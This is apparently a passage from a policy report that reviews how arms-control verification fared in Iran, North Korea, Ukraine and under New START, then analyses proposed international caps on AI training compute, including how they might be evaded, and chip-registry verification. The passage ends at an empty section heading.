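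The first objection is partly right. Nuclear inspectors can calculate how much plutonium is missing, but bacteria multiply. A gram that doubles every half hour could in theory become a tonne in ten hours, given enough nutrient, so inspectors learn very little from the starting amount. They learn little from the equipment either, because the same tanks can produce vaccines. But UNSCOM did uncover Iraq's biological programme, partly through import records. A protocol would probably have missed small programmes but made one the size of the Soviet Union's much harder to conceal.

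Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are now asked to submit voluntary yearly reports, but many don't. A support unit of a few people in Geneva collects the reports. In December 2022 the members set up a working group to discuss verification and other subjects, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025. The group's August 2025 session ended without agreement. The following month President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. In 2026 the convention still had neither a verification protocol nor inspectors.

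## What happened when states withdrew access, votes or consent, 2014–2026

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors, but four other arrangements lost most or all of theirs between 2014 and 2026. Iran shut nuclear inspectors out of almost all its sites. Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's expert panel on North Korea, blocked the renewal of a ceasefire mission in Ukraine, and stopped the inspections that had let it and the United States check each other's nuclear forces.

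### Daily inspection in Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It agreed to cut the number of its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, by about two-thirds. For 15 years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235 and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. The IAEA was not a party to the deal but began checking Iran's compliance in January 2016. According to an IAEA overview (2016), inspectors were to watch centrifuge manufacture for 20 years and have access to uranium mines for 25.

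Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day. Instruments measured the enrichment level continuously, and electronic seals sent a signal if anyone disturbed them. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which opened more sites to inspection. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said his inspectors together spent 3,000 days a year in Iran and had installed about 2,000 seals. Cameras there took about half of the surveillance images the agency collected worldwide.

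The IAEA's reports from these years found Iran mostly within the nuclear deal's limits. The United States was the first to leave the deal, when President Trump announced its withdrawal in May 2018. A year later Iran began gradually dropping its own commitments, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped applying both the deal and the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) reports that inspectors lost daily access to Natanz and Fordow on request, and could no longer check heavy water, uranium ore concentrate or the production of rotors, the tubes that spin inside a centrifuge. In June 2022 Iran also removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed for the deal.

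Inspectors lost what they call "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record from seals and cameras that lets them rely on an earlier count. Without it they have to count again, and a new count covers only what the state shows them. In June 2025 Iran's three declared enrichment plants contained more than 20,000 centrifuges, but inspectors could not tell how many others Iran had built since February 2021. The IAEA says it will not be able to restore this part of the record.

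Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force, so inspectors could still follow its declared uranium closely. In May 2025 they reported that Fordow was producing more than 34 kg a month of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from the 90% typical of weapons. In its next report, in September 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg.

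### Strikes, sanctions and missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency that it intended to open another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine it on 13 June but cancelled the visit when Israel attacked Iran that day. As of June 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

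The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Force had ended inspections, as it did in Iraq in 1998, but Iran also had a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium that still had to be found. When the attacks began, Iran's foreign minister had written that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The IAEA replied that Iran had to declare any transfer, but has received no declaration.

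In September 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections. Iran then admitted inspectors to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, the Tehran Research Reactor and three other undamaged facilities in Tehran, but to none of the bombed ones, according to *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report on Castanet. In November Grossi told the IAEA Board that more engagement was needed to restore full inspections (IAEA, 2025).

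By then the dispute over sanctions had overtaken the Cairo agreement. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal, had lifted earlier UN sanctions but let a party to the deal trigger their return by reporting a serious breach. The sanctions would resume after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that extension, and Russia and China had no way to veto the return of sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to extend the relief, and that the sanctions returned on 28 September.

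The founders of the World Trade Organization had used a similar reversal to stop a losing party from blocking a report. The procedure worked less well against Iran because the losing side rejected the result. Preventing a veto could formally restore sanctions, but it couldn't make Russia and China apply them. In a joint letter published by the United Nations (2025), Iran, Russia and China called the procedure flawed and argued that Resolution 2231 had ended on 18 October 2025, along with the IAEA's mandate to report on the deal. Russia (2026) repeated the argument for all three governments at the IAEA's Board the following June. Britain rejected it in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation* debate, citing more than 60 IAEA reports on Iran's nuclear escalation.

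On 20 November 2025 the IAEA's Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, including its location. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Iran had an obvious military reason to be reluctant to disclose the location, though it may also have had other reasons. The United States is a member of the Board, so telling the IAEA where the uranium was could also tell an attacker where to strike. This is an unusually severe case of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

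In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran replied that normal safeguards were impossible under threat of attack. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a second series of strikes, and verification stopped again. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), says inspectors had visited only Bushehr since the strikes began.

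Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum on 17 June under which Iran might dilute its enriched uranium with IAEA supervision, according to Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a condensed text of the IAEA's restricted November report. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) records the sponsors' argument that the IAEA's founding statute obliged the Board to make the referral.

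By mid-November 2026, the gaps in the IAEA's knowledge were as follows:

| What inspectors followed | Last verified | What they no longer know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuge manufacture | February 2021 | How many centrifuges Iran has |
| Heavy water and uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 | How much Iran has produced |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | May and June 2025 | Whether any equipment there still works |
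| Uranium enriched up to 60% | May and June 2025 | Where 440.9 kg is, and in what condition |
| Less enriched uranium in gas form | May and June 2025 | Where 8,599.6 kg is, and in what condition |
| Bushehr power plant | October 2026 | Little, since regular inspections continue |

The IAEA aims to detect within a month if a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium goes missing. By November, it had been unable to check Iran's stockpile for 17 months, so its report that month says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. As Tabnak points out, this does not prove that Iran has. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that the US director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. She may have been right, but other governments could not examine her evidence, and knowing that enrichment had paused would not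 tell them where the existing uranium was.

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. The Board issued its finding in June 2025, one day before Israel struck. The finding is unlikely to have caused the attack, which must have taken much longer to prepare, but the timing made Iran's accusation easier to believe. A US offer of $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work gave Iran another reason to suspect the inspectors, and Grossi promised that they would protect confidential information.

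### Who paid for the inspectors

Monitoring the 2015 deal and the Additional Protocol in Iran cost €10.4 million a year, according to the IAEA's 2025 reports. Voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million of this, or 44%. As of September 2025, donors had pledged only enough to continue the work related to the deal until the end of January 2026.

The IAEA relies on such gifts because its members have long resisted increases in its regular budget. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column from an Asia-Pacific network of nuclear policy experts, explains that governments insisted on flat budgets and then paid extra for the programmes they considered vital. In 2024 members' compulsory contributions made up €423.3 million of the IAEA's €724.1 million revenue. Voluntary payments let the agency expand its work in Iran without waiting for all its members to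 approve a larger budget, but they also left that work dependent on donors with their own views of Iran. Donors were still pledging funds years after Iran had cut off access, so a lack of money did not end the monitoring.

By 2026 the regular budget was also short of cash. In June, the EU statement *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) quoted Grossi's warning that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid. Another EU statement put unpaid contributions in the 2025 accounts at €124.2 million, nearly a third of a year's assessment. The United States and China together owe 45% of the regular budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In October, Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key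 WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) described US limits on funding for two non-proliferation agencies.

The IAEA has proposed raising its cash reserve to one-twelfth of its regular budget, and the EU supports the proposal. If the United States and China paid nothing while everyone else paid on time, that reserve would cover the shortfall for just over two months.

### A panel that needed renewing every year

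The IAEA could return to Iran at short notice, but the Panel of Experts on North Korea no longer exists. The Security Council created it in 2009 to help oversee sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes. Its eight specialists collected evidence on shipping, finance, arms sales and cybercrime from governments, companies and public records. They could enter a country only with its government's permission, and they never inspected North Korea itself. Even so, they documented tankers transferring oil to North Korean ships at sea. In March 2024 they reported that they were investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion to North Korea.

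The panel included a Russian and a Chinese expert. Their agreement made the panel's findings hard to dismiss as Western propaganda, but their membership also gave their governments a way to influence its reports. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to remove evidence of Russian violations from a report.

The UN sanctions on North Korea had no expiry date, but the mandate of the panel that monitored them had to be renewed every year. Russia could not repeal the sanctions alone, because other permanent members of the Security Council would have vetoed the attempt, but it could end the monitoring by vetoing a renewal. It did so on 28 March 2024, when thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the panel and China abstained. The panel closed on 30 April. Russia had wanted a time limit on the sanctions themselves. It also had a more immediate interest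 in ending the monitoring, since Ukraine and Western governments accused it of firing North Korean missiles at Ukrainian cities. In the panel's last weeks, UN sanctions monitors examined debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January and concluded that it was North Korean.

In October 2024, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work outside the United Nations. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States.

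| | Panel of Experts | Monitoring Team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Security Council resolution | Agreement among eleven governments |
| Participants | Eight experts, including one each from Russia and China | The United States and like-minded governments |
| Information | Governments, companies, visits by permission, public sources | Members' own information and public sources |
| Who could end it | Any permanent member of the Council, by vetoing renewal | The eleven governments |

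The MSMT's third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, came out in September 2026. It concerns North Koreans whom their government sends abroad to earn money, a practice the Security Council banned in 2017. All of them should have gone home by the end of 2019. The *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO), puts the number still abroad at between 35,600 and 101,280 and their earnings in 2025 at $450–800 million. Some build military drones in Russia, where a student visa scheme disguises the labour.

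The estimate's upper end is almost three times its lower end, which shows how little the team can observe directly. The team acknowledges that it cannot independently verify all the media reports it cites, though it has high confidence in its overall conclusions. To reduce errors, it notified 35 countries before publication and included replies that contained substantive new information. That safeguard is sensible, but outsiders still have to trust evidence that comes largely from eleven governments with similar policies on North Korea.

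No opponent can veto the team's findings, so q, the chance that a monitoring body adopts a finding, is higher than it was for the panel. The team's effect on r, the chance of a response, is less clear. In October 2026 the eleven governments and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). But by the team's figures, at least 98% of the workers are in China and Russia, which do not take part in the team.

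North Korea complains that governments set up the team outside the UN and that the world cannot recognise it, according to a Croatian news report, tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. After the team's report on overseas workers, North Korea called it a "ghost group" (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). North Korea would presumably have rejected the same findings from the panel, but China and Russia would have found them harder to ignore. The eleven governments seem to recognise this, since they still ask the Security Council to restore the panel.

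### Watching the ceasefire in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and decides by consensus. On 21 March 2014, days after Russia annexed Crimea, it agreed to Ukraine's request for a Special Monitoring Mission. The monitors were unarmed civilians, many seconded by OSCE governments. They were to report on security throughout Ukraine, but never gained access to Crimea. Once fighting broke out between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed separatists in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk, their main job was to monitor the ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons agreed in Minsk in September 2014 and February 2015.

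The mission published its findings almost every day. It counted explosions and bursts of gunfire, listed tanks and artillery in zones from which both sides had promised to remove them, and confirmed civilian casualties. It recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 and about 94,000 in 2021. The count depended partly on where its patrols and cameras were, so a lower count could also mean that monitors observed less. The mission usually reported the direction of fire without saying who was responsible, though the direction was sometimes enough to show this. After rockets killed about 30 people in Mariupol in January 2015, monitors examined the craters and traced the fire to territory that the separatists held.

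Both sides blocked patrols, but the separatists did so more often, especially near the Russian border. A separate OSCE mission watched two Russian border checkpoints, but Ukraine had lost control of about 400 km of the border. Like the inspectors at Korea's named ports, these observers could not see what crossed elsewhere. Russia refused to extend their mission beyond September 2021.

Drones let the monitors see past some of the roadblocks. In August 2018 one filmed trucks crossing the border at night on a dirt track, far from any checkpoint. That October another drone was following a convoy near the border when the mission lost contact with it. France and Germany said the evidence suggested that Russia and the separatists were responsible. The mission also repeatedly reported jamming of its drones' satellite navigation. It had photographed four types of electronic warfare equipment near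 the village of Chornukhyne in July 2018, and in April 2021 interference kept its long-range drones from taking off. When their view was blocked, monitors could still tell governments where and when it happened, but not what was being hidden.

The work was dangerous even without a general war. Joseph Stone, an American paramedic, died in April 2017 when a mission vehicle hit an explosive device, probably a mine, in separatist-held territory.

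Governments had plenty of evidence that the ceasefire was failing, and the United States and the EU already had sanctions on Russia. The mission's reports may have helped to keep those sanctions in place, though most of the sanctions also had other causes. The mission's effect is clearer at the local level, where monitors arranged short truces so that engineers could repair water pipes and power lines, which both sides wanted.

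Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the OSCE evacuated its international monitors. On 31 March Russia blocked the consensus needed to extend the mission's mandate, and four weeks later the OSCE announced that it would close the mission. That September, a court in separatist-held Luhansk sentenced two of the mission's Ukrainian employees to 13 years in prison. Because the mission required consensus, Russia had formally consented to it at the start, and monitors probably needed that consent to work in separatist territory. The consensus rule also allowed Russia, a party to the war, to end the mission, as it later ended the North Korea panel with its veto.

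### Inspectors on both sides

Russia and the United States inspected each other's largest nuclear weapons, without an international commission, under New START, a treaty in force from February 2011. Each could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers. They exchanged detailed data on their forces twice a year and notified each other whenever weapons moved or changed status. Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, and by 2020 they had made more than 300 in total.

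Satellite images show how many missile silos and submarines a state has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. New START therefore let inspectors arrive at a base at short notice and choose one missile. The host opened the missile's front section, and the inspectors counted the objects inside, which were covered to hide their design. This resembled managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that each inspected state was also an inspector and would lose its own access if it refused.

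The prospect of losing access to American sites and data did not keep Russia in the verification system of New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the two countries. Both suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They extended the treaty by five years in 2021, but when the United States tried to resume inspections in August 2022, Russia refused, complaining that sanctions over Ukraine made it hard for its inspectors to travel. The United States said they could still make the trip, and found Russia in non-compliance the following January. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its limits on weapons. Russia stopped exchanging data, and the United States withheld its own in response.

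In its last data exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. The State Department later judged that Russia had probably stayed close to the limit and might have exceeded it by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspections and data exchanges would have let the United States test that suspicion, but it had to rely on national technical means instead.

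In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, but the two governments reached no formal agreement and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, notes that this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades. Of the 128 arms control treaties it examines, the paper counts 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Its categories are loose, because it associates independent verification with an independent body but includes treaties under which the two superpowers checked each other. The paper argues that states accept verification when they feel both vulnerable and able to trust each other, which fits New START only in part. Washington and Moscow were as vulnerable to each other's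 missiles in 2023 as in 2011, but by 2023 Russia was at war with a country that the United States was arming.

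## What a cap on training compute would limit, 2023–2026

New START limited things that inspectors could count, such as missiles and warheads. A treaty on AI would also need a measurable quantity to limit, and most proposals since 2023 use the amount of computation that goes into training a model.

### From an "IAEA for AI" to draft treaties

In May 2023, OpenAI's founders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. They proposed that any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. OpenAI had already called for such an agency at a US Senate hearing, according to The Decoder. The founders also suggested limiting how fast AI capabilities could grow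 each year, but they gave no numbers for the threshold or the growth limit. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model* pointed out that the IAEA was having trouble keeping up with inspections.

Projects above OpenAI's threshold would have been subject to inspection, but not banned. In October 2023, *Taking control* proposed banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulating training between a lower "danger threshold" and that limit, and leaving training below the danger threshold unrestricted. An international body would set and update the ban's threshold. A month later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) provided a draft treaty but left negotiators to choose the cap.

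The proposals of 2025 were more detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limits that each country would impose under an international agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs, and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others) sets out a licensing system.

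Other proposals still used compute only to decide which projects to examine. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed the ideas published since 2023 and recommended a treaty of this kind. According to the forum summary *New AI safety treaty paper out*, crossing the treaty's compute threshold would trigger audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if they found the risks unacceptable.

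Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found numbers in four. Some of the limits are given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would match the computing power of a given quantity of chips. Scher and colleagues also limit post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from a very large body of data in pre-training.

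| Proposal | Ban on training above | Monitoring, reporting or licensing above | Other limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP of post-training; at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and others | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁷ |
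| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, reporting above 10¹⁸ |

Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, and they recommend that experts revise the limit regularly.

The strictest ban starts at a thousandth of the compute of the loosest. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a cap that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were already public, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would let people keep using such models but not train new ones at that scale. In Downs and colleagues' terms, this cap was deep from the start. Aguirre proposed 10²⁷ FLOP, which was at first shallow because no developer had then used that much. Miotti, who worked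 on both *Taking control* and *A Narrow Path*, moved from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ within two years, which suggests that the size of current models influences the choice of cap as much as any measurement of danger does.

### A ban is different from a duty

Several laws already use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A company that crosses such a threshold may still train and sell its model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the existing thresholds and finds that they all trigger obligations and that none of these obligations depends on inference, the computation a model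 performs when people use it.

Companies have much less reason to hide a training run under these laws than they would under a ban. A developer that hides a run from the European Commission saves the cost of compliance and risks a fine. Hiding one from a treaty commission would give it a model that its rivals could not legally build. The gain from cheating (G in the deterrence condition) would therefore be much larger under a ban, so a good record of voluntary reporting in Europe would be weak evidence of how well states would observe a cap.

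### How long it takes to break a cap

The time a training run needs depends on its size, the number of chips and how fast they work:

time = FLOP ÷ (chips × speed × share of speed achieved).

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A thousand reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time.

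| Cap | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

With a cap of 10²⁷ operations, inspectors could concentrate on the owners of very large clusters, and even a cluster of 100,000 chips would need most of a year to break the limit. The same cluster could break a cap of 10²⁴ in seven hours, between other jobs. Detecting a violation within a month, the IAEA's goal for missing plutonium, would then be far too slow, so inspectors would need a continuous record of what the chips were doing.

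The same formula helps explain why Scher and colleagues allow so few chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 18 days to reach the proposed monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach the proposed ban at 10²⁴. But an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer who trained in 8-bit and achieved 50% of the higher speed would reach the two limits in about a week and two years. A treaty would have to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

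Limits on computing speed can matter more than the cap on total training compute. A cluster within the limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, even at full speed. Aguirre's speed limit instead restricts how fast a finished model may run.

### Why a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. If the factor is 3, a model that would take 10²⁷ FLOP today will fit under a cap of 10²⁴ in a little over six years. If it is 60, the model will fit in about 20 months, which could be less time than it takes to negotiate a treaty.

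Algorithms may not keep improving at past rates under a cap, especially if it left developers with less compute for the experiments that produce better ones. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A commission might get very little warning of the next such invention.

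One response is to keep lowering the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts adjust it whenever a model uses less compute to match the best earlier scores on a broad set of tests. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's thresholds without full approval from the European Parliament. An international body that needed unanimity would find it harder to change a cap.

A lower cap also requires inspectors to watch smaller groups of chips. If the cap fell by a factor of 3 each year, the allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to shrink to fewer than two within two years. *The Closing Window* argues that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

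Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well. They acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but think these are necessary and would affect only the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills. Governments would check compliance through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers, and inspectors would make sure that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. This would be much harder than counting chips, because a new algorithm has no weight or power consumption to measure, and a researcher can memorize it and take it across a border.

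### Compute spent after pre-training

A cap on pre-training would also miss much of what makes a model useful. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for getting advanced capabilities while staying below a threshold. A developer can adapt an existing smaller model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or spend more computation when the model answers questions. Adapting a model through fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to pre-train it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

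Extra computation when a model is used can greatly improve its results. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, and its user can check whether an answer is right. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 88%, with no further training. This method works less well where answers are hard to check, but it suits writing software and proving theorems fairly well.

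GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, showed how quickly the relationship between training compute and capability can change. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. On that trend, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on improving post-training. If so, a cap set between the two amounts would have allowed GPT-5 but not GPT-4.5.

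Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, nevertheless expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned how to scale up post-training. It also thought the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. A treaty could close part of the gap by counting all the training that contributed to a model, or by limiting post-training separately, as Scher and colleagues do, but neither rule would cover the computation a model uses when it runs.

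Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. The cap still applies to the total, but inspectors have to find all the sites and recognise that they are training the same model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a simulation study, found that sites too small to be monitored under the rules of Scher and colleagues could together exceed the cap in those rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind in which researchers trained a comparable model over connections with about a hundredth of the capacity previously needed.

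### Is compute the right thing to limit?

The main argument for limiting compute is that a limit would be practical to enforce. Aguirre compares compute with enriched uranium because large amounts of both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. The most advanced AI chips come from a handful of companies, so governments could enforce a limit without watching everybody who owns a computer. Software is harder to control because it costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. A cap also applies before a dangerous model exists. Tests of a model's abilities come later and, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out, can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

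The main objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Aguirre himself calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. He notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4. A similarly specialised model could be dangerous in biology and remain far below every cap in the table.

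Hooker's objection is strongest against a law that uses compute to sort safe models from dangerous ones. It is weaker against a treaty meant to stop developers from building ever larger general models, because such a treaty can be useful even if it misses some dangerous small ones. But the treaty would have to state that purpose clearly, because governments that believed a cap kept them safe from AI in general might neglect the risks it didn't cover.

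### Limiting a share of compute

A cap on single training runs also leaves out the experiments that lead up to them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, using new evidence from the stock market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A company could obey such a cap and still spend most of its research compute on finding better algorithms.

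In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose directly limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. Such research includes experiments on algorithms and data, the training of more capable models, and the company's own use of AI for either purpose. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of the company's compute then goes to serving customers. Each company would publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

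In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a more conditional version. Governments would first decide at what point AI systems that do AI research pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, and recommend preparing for it without yet committing to it.

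A limit on the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities research would cover experiments and would slow the algorithmic progress that makes a fixed cap less effective over time. But it would not limit the company's total compute. If a company cut capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute while doubling its stock of chips every year, that research would be using as much compute as before in about 20 months.

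The categories are also much less clear than a count of FLOP. Dean and Larsen admit they cannot precisely define capabilities research, and many experiments improve both safety and performance. They also judge their basic auditing method too weak to verify a slowdown, though they think additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. An auditor who knows only about the chips a company has declared can calculate each category's share of the declared compute, but not its share of the company's actual total.

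## Counting AI chips and finding hidden data centres

Verifying any limit on compute, whether on one training run or on a share of a company's work, requires knowing which chips exist. As with nuclear material, inspectors would find it easier to check that a state's declaration is correct than that it is complete. They can count 10,000 accelerators in a declared building, but they can't learn from that count whether the state left another building off its list.

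### The declaration and the registry

A state that joined a compute agreement would first declare how many AI chips of each model it has, who owns them and where they are. Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras so that none could be removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such inspections could start at once because they require access to data centres but no new technology.

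The commission would then keep a registry with an entry for each chip, giving its serial number, owner and location. The bookkeeping resembles the material balance of a nuclear plant, but chips come in whole units, so inspectors don't have to allow for measurement error. A site that starts the year with 12,000 chips, receives 5,000, sends away 2,000 and scraps 300 should have 14,700. If inspectors count 14,684, 16 chips are missing and the operator has to explain why. Inspectors would also have to watch the scrapping. Iraq destroyed missiles with no inspectors present, and the gaps in its accounts lasted more than a decade.

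The number of chips inspectors have to check depends on how small a loss they need to detect. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so inspectors would want to notice if 16 chips out of 14,700 were missing. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, they would need about 2,500 random checks, compared with about 300 if 1% of the chips were missing. Electronic checks could make even a full count easy. Erich Grunewald, a researcher in compute governance, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically.

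### From the factory to the data centre

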